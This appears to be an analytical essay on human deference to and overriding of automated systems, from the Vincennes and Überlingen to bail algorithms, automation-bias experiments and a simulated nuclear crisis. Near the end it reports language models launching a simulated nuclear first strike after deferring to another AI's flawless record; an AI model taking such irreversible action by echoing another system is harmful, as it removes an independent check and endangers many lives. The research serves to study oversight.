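Those screens could not show altitude in real time, so anyone who wanted it had to read a smaller console display. The tactical information coordinator, whose display would have shown the aircraft climbing, kept calling out that it was descending. Navy medical officers suggested that stress had led him to distort the data to fit the attack he expected, which they called "scenario fulfillment". The captain's main adviser on air defence passed on the reports without checking his own console display. He testified that he had trusted people he knew to be reliable.

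Three other men thought the aircraft was descending, but Crowe noted that it was unclear whether they had concluded this independently. If they got the idea from the coordinator's reports, the captain was relying on little more than one man's mistake.

The captain, Will Rogers, had less than four minutes between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire. His ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time, and a sharp turn had thrown books and equipment to the floor. One crew member jumped up and said the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. On the frigate USS Sides, about 18 miles away, at least one operator thought the aircraft was a pilgrim flight, and the frigate's captain judged it no threat. His decision was easier because the aircraft was not heading for his ship.

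### Would the correct data have saved the airliner?

Fogarty thought Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the data in Aegis's command computers. General George Crist, Fogarty's immediate superior, thought the last report of a rapid descent might have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that either error had been decisive, because an attacker could use a civilian code or no code at all, and an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack.

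Crowe is right that the correct data did not prove the aircraft harmless. But the false code and false descent made an attack seem more likely, and Rogers had little reliable evidence to the contrary. He could infer little from the aircraft's silence, since more than half of the ship's warnings were on a military frequency. The airline pilot was probably too busy to monitor the civilian distress frequency, and the warnings' wording did not make clear which aircraft the ship was calling.

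The base rate was also hard for Rogers to judge. Over the previous month, American ships in the Gulf had challenged aircraft 150 times, and 125 of those challenges were to Iranian military aircraft and only two to airliners. But at least 1,775 commercial flights passed through Oman's control centre in a single week. A crew would therefore expect a fighter if it judged by past challenges, but an airliner if it judged by all air traffic.

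Calling this algorithm aversion is misleading because Aegis gave no verdict for the crew to reject, and most of them never noticed that their beliefs conflicted with its measurements. The remedies reflected this. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors*, Defense Secretary Frank Carlucci planned to change the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests. Crowe wanted the large screens to show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending.

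### Überlingen, 2002

Late on 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner with 69 people aboard and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with a crew of two were flying at 36,000 feet on crossing paths near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which, unlike Aegis, gave direct advice. *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, the BFU, reconstructs the last minute from flight recorders, radar and the Tupolev's TCAS computer.

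| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 21:34:49 | The Zurich controller begins telling the Tupolev crew to descend |
| 21:34:56 | TCAS advises the Tupolev crew to climb and the Boeing crew to descend |
| 21:35:03 | The controller repeats his instruction to the Tupolev crew |
| 21:35:19 | The Boeing crew report a TCAS descent, but the controller does not hear them |
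| 21:35:24 | TCAS advises the Tupolev crew to climb faster |
| 21:35:32 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet, killing all 71 people |

The Tupolev crew were already starting to descend when TCAS advised them to climb. The copilot, who had no official duties on that flight, said, "It says: 'climb'". The instructor in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. A moment later, the navigator said the Boeing was going to pass beneath them. He was right that it was going down, which was a good reason to climb, but nobody acted on his remark.

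The controller knew less than the Tupolev crew thought. He was alone, moving between two workstations, and his visual collision warning was out of service. His screen did not show the Boeing's descent until eight seconds before the collision. He also told the crew that the Boeing was ahead to their right, when it was ahead to their left.

The crew had good reason to trust the controller, because the rules in 2002 contradicted one another. One international document warned pilots against manoeuvring opposite to TCAS advice, while another let them use their best judgement. The Tupolev's own manual forbade such manoeuvres in one chapter but in another described air traffic control and looking outside as the most important means of avoiding a collision. The crew had trained on TCAS but never practised with it in a simulator.

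Either the controller's instructions or those from TCAS could have prevented the collision if both crews had followed the same source, but the Tupolev's crew followed the controller and the Boeing's followed TCAS. If the Boeing had stayed level, the Tupolev's descent of about 1,100 feet would have taken it safely underneath. If both crews had followed TCAS, its standard rate of climb and descent would have put the two aircraft roughly 1,400 feet apart.

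TCAS could not save the two aircraft in this situation. It can reverse its advice when an aircraft goes the wrong way, but only once the aircraft are more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. These two were descending almost together, so they never met that condition.

### The Patriot shootdowns, 2003

On 23 March 2003, early in the Iraq war, an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, and the battery's crew believed they were its target.

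Britain's board of inquiry found that the software's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles in general and should have been narrower, based on the weapons Iraq might have. The Tornado's transponder apparently failed to answer the battery's query, and the battery had poor communications with its headquarters. The operators had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The board concluded that if they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as it changed course.

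Ten days later another Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18, killing the pilot, after its system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. Between the two incidents, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot fired at the radar and damaged it.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, pointed out in 2005 that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties among some 60 Patriot batteries. With so many flights, even a very rare error was likely to occur. The batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, only about one per 20,000 sorties, but those two made up 18% of the eleven targets they engaged. The other nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles.

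The figure for anti-radiation missiles was probably worse. As far as is publicly known, Iraq fired none, and if so, every alarm of that type was false. The operators needed to know this base rate, but the classification on their screen did not include it.

These shootdowns fit the usual account of automation bias better than the Vincennes fits algorithm aversion. But the operators were doing roughly what the Army had trained them to do, and calling the deaths a failure of individual judgement would understate the responsibility of the people who wrote the software and the training.

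### Why pilots follow TCAS over the controller

The BFU concluded that the design of TCAS allows only one procedure, in which pilots follow its advice at once and then tell the controller. After the accident, the International Civil Aviation Organization tightened its rules accordingly, and pilots must now follow TCAS even if a controller tells them otherwise, unless following it would endanger the aircraft. Eurocontrol, which coordinates European air traffic, gives avoiding the ground as an example of a higher priority, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

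There are good reasons for this standing rule of deference. TCAS measures almost exactly what matters. It queries the other aircraft's transponder, calculates the distance from the time the reply takes, and gets the altitude from the reply itself. It recalculates the time to closest approach every second, whereas the Überlingen controller's radar picture updated every 12 seconds. At high altitude, TCAS warns the crew about 48 seconds before closest approach and advises a manoeuvre at about 35 seconds.

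Engineers can also check TCAS against real encounters by comparing its advice with what the aircraft did. Many encounters are on record because airliners often pass near one another, radar and flight recorders preserve their paths, and TCAS has been mandatory in the United States since 1993 and in Europe since 2000.

The two TCAS computers also coordinate, so that one crew climbs while the other descends. A pilot therefore has a reason to follow the advice even if TCAS is no better than she is at spotting a collision, because the other pilot is probably following the matching advice and going the other way could cause a collision. Germany's rules reflected this in 2000, advising pilots who rejected TCAS advice never to manoeuvre in the opposite direction.

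Finally, obeying a false alarm usually does little harm. The crew climb or descend a few hundred feet and then return to their assigned altitude. If an unnecessary manoeuvre did one ten-thousandth of the harm of a collision, the crew should obey whenever the chance of a collision was above about 0.01%. A pilot could therefore be 99% sure that TCAS was wrong and still be right to follow it.

The rule that pilots follow TCAS also applies only to its alarms. TCAS cannot detect an aircraft without a working transponder, so nobody may treat the lack of an alarm as proof that no other aircraft is nearby. International rules require controllers to keep aircraft apart as if none of them had TCAS.

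### Which conditions a nuclear warning system meets

The Patriot and a nuclear warning system can be held to the same conditions, with one more for deception.

| Condition | TCAS | Patriot in 2003 | Nuclear warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measures the thing in question directly | Yes | Path yes, identity no | Missile in flight yes, purpose no |
| Has a long record of similar cases | Yes | Little from combat | Many launches, no nuclear attack |
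| Gives both sides compatible advice | Yes | No | No |
| A false alarm is cheap to obey | Usually | No | Only for checks and minor precautions |
| Nobody has a strong motive to deceive it | Usually | No | No |

A satellite or radar can measure a missile's flight but not its purpose, as the Norwegian rocket of 1995 showed. A system that infers an enemy's intentions relies on even less direct measurement.

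TCAS computers exchange data so that two aircraft don't make conflicting manoeuvres. Nuclear warning systems lack this coordination, so one state's precautions can provoke the other into steps that seem to confirm the first alarm. Officials can use a hotline, but they need time to do so and some reason to believe the answer.

The harm done by obeying a false alarm matters most in deciding whether officers must defer to the warning system. Whatever they think of an alarm, a rule that they must always report it, check other sensors and wake their superiors would easily meet the conditions for deference. A rule that they must always launch would fail almost all of those conditions. A rule that they must prepare bombers is harder to judge, because the step is reversible but an enemy may see it. Strategic Air Command's duty officer was under a standing rule of this kind in June 1980, when a computer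 fault set off the alert.

Short warning time is a weaker argument for deferring to the machine than it first appears. The Patriot operators had about a minute and the pilots at Überlingen about half that, so neither had much time to check the machine. The pilots could have obeyed safely because a needless climb would have done little harm, but the Patriot operators could obey only by firing.

### What accident reports leave out

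Investigators of these modern accidents had excellent evidence of how people and machines came to disagree. The Vincennes data tapes were especially valuable because the crew misremembered events. Several men recalled the aircraft's altitude as about 7,800 feet. Fogarty traced one man's figure to a moment 33 seconds after the missile hit, when the wreckage was falling.

Crowe first told the public that the airliner had been diving and was outside its air corridor, but Fogarty's findings contradicted him on both points, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*. Without the tapes, people might still believe that the airliner had behaved like an attacker.

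The tapes preserved the data in the command computers, but investigators could not reconstruct how the captain and his senior officers had used their own displays. The Navy was also judging its own people, and Fogarty found no negligence. His measurements deserve more trust than his finding on blame, because most of them count against the crew.

Accident reports, however many there are, can't show how often overriding a machine is a mistake, because investigators write them after somebody has died. Suppose operators overrule a machine 100 times and are right 95 times, and each of the five mistakes causes an accident. The accident reports would then describe five overrides, all of them wrong. The surviving record of nuclear false alarms is biased the opposite way, towards alarms that people rightly disbelieved. These biases make it unsurprising that Petrov's case seems to favour human doubt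 and Überlingen seems to favour obedience.

Whether people learn from an incident also depends on its outcome. In January 2001, seventeen months before Überlingen, two Japan Airlines aircraft nearly collided after one crew followed a controller's instruction to descend against TCAS advice to climb. About 100 people were injured, but nobody died. The same conflict between controller and machine arose at Überlingen, and the international rules on which to follow were still contradictory by then.

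Hindsight makes past mistakes look easier to avoid than they were. The psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in 1975 that people tend to think an outcome was more likely all along once they know it happened. Everyone who reads about Opana Point today knows that the aircraft were Japanese. A fairer test of Tyler's judgement would include all the mornings when an officer correctly assumed that a large echo was friendly, but nobody held an inquiry into those.

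## What happens when professionals overrule a statistical prediction

Researchers can measure how often overriding a machine is a mistake only in a field where people receive many similar predictions, overrule some of them and later learn what happened. Mental health care, hiring and the criminal courts come closest to meeting these conditions.

### Meehl and the broken leg

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing two ways of predicting what a person will do. In clinical prediction, a professional studies the information and forms a judgement. In statistical prediction, a formula based on earlier cases combines the information the same way every time. According to *Clinical versus statistical prediction* (2005), a review of his work, Meehl concluded that the research already strongly favoured the formula.

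In Meehl's broken-leg case, the psychologist should overrule the formula. The formula predicts a man will go to the cinema, but the psychologist knows he has just broken his leg. According to the encyclopedia article *Paul Meehl*, the override is justified because the psychologist can be sure of the injury, the injury is closely linked to staying at home, and the formula left it out. Meehl thought mental health professionals rarely had evidence this clear and so could rarely justify an override.

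Some arithmetic supports his caution. Suppose a formula answers a yes-or-no question correctly 80% of the time. A professional who overrules it at random will be wrong in 80% of those cases. Her overrides improve accuracy only if the formula is wrong in more than half of the cases she picks, although it is wrong in only a fifth of all cases. If the formula is right 95% of the time, it must be more than ten times as likely to be wrong in the cases she picks as it is overall.

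Many researchers have since repeated Meehl's comparison. Grove, Zald and colleagues (2000), in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, combined studies of human health and behaviour and found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Formulas did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis. The meta-analysis covered 136 studies, of which no more than 5% favoured the clinician, according to Meehl's 1996 preface to his book (quoted in *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*). In many of the others, formulas and clinicians were about equally accurate.

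These studies compare professionals with a formula across all cases. They don't show what happens when professionals see the formula's prediction and overrule it only occasionally. Someone less accurate than the formula overall could still improve on it by overruling it only in "broken leg" cases, where they know a decisive fact that the formula leaves out. The argument for deferring to the formula because of its track record assumes that people usually can't recognise these exceptions, and studies of actual overrides can test that assumption.

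### Managers who overruled a hiring test

Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that hired for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. An online test rated each applicant green (most promising), yellow or red. The firms encouraged their hiring managers to use the ratings but let them choose whom to hire.

The study's main measure of workers was how long they stayed. Half of them left within about three months, after the firms had paid for weeks of training. The test evidently contained useful information, because workers stayed about 25% longer once a location began using it.

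A manager made an exception by hiring an applicant the test had rated lower (green was the top rating, then yellow, then red) than one who went unhired. If managers made exceptions only when they knew something the test had missed, those who made more exceptions should have hired better workers. Hoffman and colleagues found the opposite among 445 managers. Workers stayed in the job for 6% to 7% less time if their manager's exception rate was one standard deviation above average.

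The data recorded hires but not job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would wrongly appear to have overruled the test. To address this, the team compared managers at the same location who had similar applicants. The pattern also held when they looked only at cases with at least as many green applicants as hires, where a manager was less likely to run out of green ones.

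A more direct check compared applicants whom managers had passed over but hired in a later month with those hired ahead of them. Green applicants who had been passed over stayed about 4% longer than the yellow ones hired first, though this estimate is imprecise, and about 14% longer than the red ones. The managers do not seem to have been accepting shorter stays in exchange for faster workers either. Among the quarter of workers whose hourly output was known, those hired by managers who made many exceptions were no more productive.

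The check on passed-over applicants is the best evidence that the exceptions themselves were mistakes, but it leaves out green applicants who were never hired. Some of them may have had faults that the managers noticed. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that private judgement may be worth more in skilled jobs, and that some managers may have had valuable information, though their study does not identify which ones.

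### Judges who overruled bail recommendations

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) found that a minority of judges improved on an algorithm's recommendations. The paper covers 62 judges in a large American city who decided whether to release defendants before trial. By law, the judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested for a new crime. The algorithm scored this risk and recommended release or detention. Over 37,855 cases, the judges overruled 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

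A judge may overrule an algorithm because she is stricter or more lenient than its designers, even if she agrees with its estimate of the risk. To separate strictness from skill at predicting, Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at her own release rate. If she released 80% of defendants, they compared those people with the 80% whom the algorithm rated safest. If more of her group went on to miss court or face arrest, she had predicted worse than the algorithm.

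The comparison is incomplete because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judge jailed, and nobody knows what they would have done. However, the court assigned people arrested at the same time and place to judges almost at random, so different judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released almost everyone below a given risk score, and their cases showed how such defendants behaved when free. The researchers used the pattern across all the judges to estimate what would have happened if everyone below that score had been released.

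When judges overruled the algorithm, they raised the rate of missed court dates and new arrests by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the rest did better. Nearly 70% of all the judges could have done better by flipping a coin to decide when to overrule it.

The better judges were hard to identify. They had about as many years of experience as the others, and they overruled the algorithm about as often and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. The one notable difference in their backgrounds was that they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

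The better and weaker judges seem to have differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and financial resources, while the others put more weight on demographic facts such as race. The weaker judges also became more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while free before trial, even though that vivid event was almost no help in predicting what the next defendant would do.

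So most of the judges had reasons that felt like broken legs (decisive facts the algorithm didn't have) but weren't. Angelova and colleagues acknowledge that this account of the judges' reasoning is only suggestive. The judges also had few chances to discover a real broken leg. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, and they typically asked no questions during the hearing itself, which lasted less than five minutes. A professional who can look for more evidence might do better.

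Making judges more answerable did not obviously help. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (2024), the same researchers found that just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain, but misconduct rates hardly changed.

### Why adding a person can lower accuracy

The bail study compares people using a machine with the machine alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) makes similar comparisons across 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. In more than 95% of the systems studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output.

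The differences here are in standard deviations, a scale on which 0.2 is usually considered small and 0.5 medium. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64, but worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. Adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 when the AI was better alone, but when the person was better alone, the combination beat the person alone by 0.46.

One set of experiments within the meta-analysis used the same design and an equally accurate AI on different tasks:

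| Share of correct answers | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. In the hotel review task, people did barely better than chance and could not tell which of the AI's answers to reject, whereas in the bird task they knew enough to use its correct answers and discard many of its mistakes. This explanation is plausible, but the meta-analysis did not test it directly.

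The case for human overrides is weakest where people most want a machine's help. If a state builds a warning system because its officers can't detect a certain kind of attack, those officers will probably also be poor at spotting the system's errors about it. They may still do well on questions they understand better than the system, such as whether another country has announced a rocket test.

Comparison with the better of the two is demanding, because researchers learn which is better only by testing both. An organisation that doesn't know which is better may reasonably combine them to avoid relying entirely on the worse one.

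### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Newer evidence complicates this picture but changes it little. The bail study appeared in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025, and its abstract there still reports that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm and 10% did better. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, reports that judges in one trial followed the algorithm's recommendations 70% of the time and that several other studies found frequent overrides. How often judges follow or override an algorithm doesn't alone show whether they were right.

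A field trial of student advising at Georgia State University is more favourable to human discretion. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites the trial's estimate that advisers plausibly used information the algorithm lacked in about two-thirds of their interventions. This suggests advisers often have the kind of knowledge a good override requires. But most of the bail judges also used outside information, and it made their decisions worse, so the estimate is not evidence that two-thirds of the interventions were right.

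A recommendation can also change what people do without changing what they believe. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges decided differently once a recommendation was added, even though the algorithm's predictions stayed the same. The underlying study, Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that recommending leniency raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30% to 40%. Albright thinks a recommendation may change the consequences of certain decisions for the judge. For instance, a judge who follows the recommendation may expect less blame if the defendant commits a crime. A duty officer could have the same motive for passing on an alarm she does not believe.

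The largest recent collection of results covers experiments, not field studies. For *AutoAnalysis* (2026), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone used AI agents to find and summarise 420 papers on people working with generative AI, almost none of which had been in their earlier meta-analysis. As in that meta-analysis, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.35. The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so some of the data may be wrong, but the agreement with their earlier work makes the broad pattern more credible.

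Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. This is only a correlation, but it fits the bird and hotel results. It suggests that a warning centre might do better if the computer sorted the sensor data and officers looked for evidence the computer doesn't have, instead of judging the same data again.

### What carries over to strategic warning

The bail judges handled an average of about 610 cases each and overruled the algorithm in about 110 of them. Even so, most estimates for individual judges were too imprecise for Angelova and colleagues to say reliably which judges had beaten the algorithm, so they could estimate only the share who had.

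A warning agency has much less evidence to judge by. By the usual statistical standards, it would need around 200 overrides with known outcomes to distinguish an officer whose overrides are right 60% of the time from one who is only guessing. Those cases would also have to include real attacks, and no agency will ever have such a record for nuclear attacks. Survey experiments with military scenarios can supply more decisions, but the researchers have to invent the correct answers.

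The machine's accuracy is just as hard to measure. The formulas in Meehl's tradition succeed because they draw on earlier cases with known outcomes, and the city in the bail study had tested its algorithm on its own defendants and updated it several times. There are no such cases for nuclear missile attacks, so the general finding that formulas beat experts is weak evidence that a computer would recognise an attack better than an officer would. The finding does not favour the officer either, because the officer has never seen an attack.

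The findings apply better to narrower questions, such as whether a heat source is a rocket, because launches are common and other sensors soon show whether a detection was correct. An agency could record each officer's judgements and score them using the bail study's method. If an officer accepted 30 of 100 detections as launches, the agency could compare them with the 30 that the computer rated most likely. This would show whether she was adding information or was just more cautious than the computer's designers. But skill at recognising rockets may not carry over to recognising the start of a war.

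Acting on a warning about an enemy's intentions can hide whether the warning was right, much as jailing a defendant hides what the defendant would have done if released. If a state raises its alert level and no attack follows, the alert may have deterred the enemy, or the enemy may never have planned to attack. The bail researchers could address this problem only because many judges saw similar defendants. Without that comparison, they could conclude only that between 0% and 98% of judges did worse than the algorithm. A similar comparison isn't available for strategic warnings, because a government makes one decision in each crisis and no other government faces the same crisis.

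Averages can be relevant even to a single, unique decision. Someone with only one decision to make should still prefer a source that is right 95% of the time to one that is right 70% of the time, if both figures apply to her situation. In nuclear warning, nobody knows whether they do. A country that launches on a false alarm also cannot recover and learn from its mistake, as a firm can after a bad hire.

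Duty officers sometimes have much better evidence than the judges in the bail study had, so the 90% from that study should not be read as the chance that an officer who rejects an alarm is mistaken. In June 1980 the sensors showed no attack, which was close to a "broken leg", a fact strong enough to justify overruling the prediction. The 1995 launch notice would have been similar evidence if it had reached the Russian radar crews. An officer who only has a feeling that the alarm is wrong is more like the judges who did worse than chance.

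An agency can't rely on seniority to decide whose intuition to trust, because experience did not predict who judged better. It can require an officer who rejects an alarm to state the fact behind her doubt and whether the system already had it. Her superior can then check that fact, which is easier than assessing her judgement.

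## Experiments on people who disagree with a machine

Records of real decisions can show that most people who overrule a prediction do worse as a result, but they rarely show why. In an experiment, the researcher knows the correct answer, chooses when the machine will be wrong, and can change one detail at a time. However, the participants are usually students or survey respondents, and no lives depend on their answers.

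### Too much trust and too little

In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published the best-known early experiment on automation bias. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) treated it as a warning about cockpit design. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes in detail what appears to be the same experiment.

Eighty students used a simple flight simulator, keeping a marker on a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that announced when a gauge or the map needed a response and which button to press. Of the 100 such events, the aid missed six and gave the wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

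Students with the aid overlooked 41% of the events it failed to announce, while students without it overlooked only 3% of the same events. Those with the aid also followed about 65% of its wrong instructions. This was clearly automation bias, because the students had access to a source they knew was better. The missed events also mean that a silent warning system may make its operators less likely to notice a threat themselves.

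Even so, students with the aid did better overall, handling 89 of the 100 events correctly against 84 for the others. The aid failed in 12% of events. If it had failed in about 20% and the students had trusted it as much, it would no longer have improved their scores. These scores count every event equally, but in a warning centre one false alarm or missed attack could matter more than years of correct reports.

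The students underestimated the aid, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were right when 94% were. They probably followed the wrong ones because they had not looked at the gauges, rather than because they had looked and still believed the aid. If so, requiring operators to check another source would help more than telling them that the machine makes mistakes.

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports the opposite error, in which people trust a model too little. In the first of its five studies, 361 people used information from business students' applications to predict how well the students had done on their course. A statistical model also made predictions about these students. Some participants first watched the model make 15 forecasts, some made 15 themselves, some did both and some did neither. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's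 would determine a cash bonus.

In all five studies by Dietvorst and his co-authors, a model made more accurate forecasts than people did. Yet participants who had seen the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had seen it beat the human forecaster. The researchers concluded that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who makes the same mistake. Logg (2019) points out that others have cited their paper as evidence of how often people use algorithms in general, although it is about the effect of seeing one err.

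A follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2020), reported that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. An officer who could move a machine's estimate by a few percentage points might accept it more readily, but a small adjustment would not help if the machine had mistaken a gas fire for a missile.

Frequent false alarms reduce people's trust in a warning system, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect. In a 1995 experiment by James Bliss and colleagues, most people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were real. If one alarm in four was real, they responded to roughly a quarter of them.

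Matching responses to the odds is a poor policy if the alarms all look alike. People should respond to every alarm if a 25% chance of a real threat justifies a response, and to none if it doesn't. The mistake would be much worse with the quiet-day alarm discussed earlier, which had a 1% chance of being real and was worth checking at any chance above about 0.1%. An operator who matched her responses to the odds would check one alarm in 100 and ignore 99% of real attacks.

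### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; final version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn tested how people respond to advice on a military task. They surveyed 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Britain, Sweden, Australia, Japan and South Korea.

Participants had to say whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or to an enemy, judging by features such as the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds with only seven or ten seconds to look. In most rounds they then received advice from either an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. The survey described the adviser either as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still going through it. The advice was right or wrong at random.

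Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. A well-tested human changed more minds than a well-tested AI, but an AI still in testing changed more minds than a human still in training.

Horowitz and Kahn also scored participants on their knowledge of AI and their familiarity and experience with it. After AI advice, people with the lowest scores had a 20% chance of changing their answer, compared with 25% for those with middling scores and 16% for those with the highest. Horowitz and Kahn interpret the peak as automation bias among people who know just enough about AI to be overconfident about it.

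This interpretation wrongly treats every change of answer alike, whether a person corrects a mistake because of good advice or abandons a right answer. Someone who never changed her answer would look free of automation bias, even though she rejected all correct advice.

The paper's appendix has better evidence. Among participants who had done badly during practice, Horowitz and Kahn looked at changes that either corrected a mistake or introduced one. For people with little AI background, about half of these changes were corrections, which is no better than chance. For those with the most background, nearly 70% were corrections. This suggests better judgement, though people who know more about AI may also differ in other ways.

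Another awkward feature of the design is that the survey made the advice right or wrong at random, so the "extensively tested" adviser was no more accurate than the one still in training. Participants who believed the description had good reason to follow an adviser that was no better than chance.

### West Point cadets and civilians

Kahn and colleagues, who made the claim about the Vincennes that the Navy's investigation contradicts, repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Army's academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured errors only in the easier rounds with an AI adviser. Participants in those rounds could check the aircraft's features against a guide, so following wrong advice was a mistake even if the adviser sounded reliable.

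| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Easy rounds with AI advice | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not change answer after correct advice | 229 (44%) | 718 (45%) |
| Estimated chance of following the advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The percentages in the second and third rows are shares of all these rounds, including those in which the error was impossible. The advice was right in about half the rounds, and in those nobody could follow wrong advice. The figures in the last row are about twice as high because they come from a regression that used only the 870 rounds with wrong advice. The regression also adjusted for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and attitudes to AI. Its figures are the better guide to what happens when the machine is wrong, but even they are probably too low, because if a participant's first answer was already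 wrong, the wrong advice would have matched it.

The figures for rejecting correct advice are much less useful. If about half the advice was correct, both groups "rejected" correct advice roughly 90% of the time, which is hard to believe. Kahn and colleagues probably counted every unchanged answer as a rejection, including those that already matched the advice. They describe filtering for advice that contradicted the first answer, but the totals don't fit this. The cadets had five easy rounds each and received AI advice in about 44% of them, or about 520 rounds in total, almost exactly the number in the table.

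Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were much more likely to reject correct advice than to follow wrong advice, and that cadets were no better than civilians at accepting correct advice. Neither conclusion is reliable. The cadets got 77% of the practice rounds right, against 52% for the civilians, so their first answers probably agreed with correct advice more often. Cadets may therefore have refused correct advice less often, despite the similar totals.

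The finding that cadets were less likely to follow wrong advice is stronger, because it holds after the adjustments. The cadets also made sensible use of the information in the survey, changing their answers nearly twice as often for a fully tested adviser as for one still in testing. The civilians made almost no distinction between the two.

It is less clear that military training was the cause. The civilians came from nine countries and had taken the survey three years earlier, before chatbots became common. The cadets were also offered a small course credit, and fewer than half of those invited completed the survey. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the training made the difference. Cadets are still students, and they may behave differently after ten years of working with a system that is almost always right.

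People may be easier to sway when they can't check the answer. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), Holbrook, Holman and colleagues had participants distinguish enemy fighters from civilians in a simulation that left them uncertain. Participants reversed their judgements when a robot adviser disagreed with them at random.

### A simulated nuclear crisis

One experiment comes much closer to the case where only the machine supports an alarm. Tao's *AI-nuclear integration* summarises an undergraduate thesis in which 113 people worked through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 early-warning indicators. Participants had one minute and 45 seconds to estimate the chance that North Korea would launch a nuclear attack and to decide whether to strike first.

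Two of the three groups also saw risk assessments that they believed came from a language model trained on military data, but Tao had written them. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. The AI made no errors in these crises for one group and one error for the other, when it reported a high risk although the indicators showed a low one.

In the fifth crisis the indicators did not look especially dangerous, but the AI put the chance of a North Korean launch at 67% and recommended a first strike.

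| Group | Launched a first strike | Number of people that fits the percentage |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% | 3 of 34 |
| AI that had failed once | 9.1% | 4 of 44 |
| AI with a flawless record | 31.4% | 11 of 35 |

The AI's flawless record made people more than three times as likely to launch as those without an AI. But the comparison depends on 11 people in one group and three in another, so the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 40 percentage points. Most participants also had no relevant expertise, and Tao tested only one crisis in which the AI and the indicators disagreed.

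Tao says that real operators could be more cautious, because they would know that lives were at stake, or more trusting, after months or years of correct reports instead of four. Tao doesn't claim to know which effect is larger.

Tao also ran the experiment on two language models that are now several generations old, with ten runs in each condition. Without AI advice, neither model launched in the final crisis. After the flawless record, GPT-3.5 launched in nine runs out of ten and GPT-4 in four. Ten runs are too few to estimate the rates precisely, and newer models may behave differently. But the result shows that a second AI isn't necessarily an independent check if it can read the first one's conclusion, so Tao recommends keeping such systems apart.

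### When it is reasonable to follow a flawless adviser

Tao uses the term "automation bias" for the effect of the flawless record. That label is correct only if participants relied on the AI more than its accuracy warranted, but they had little information about its accuracy.

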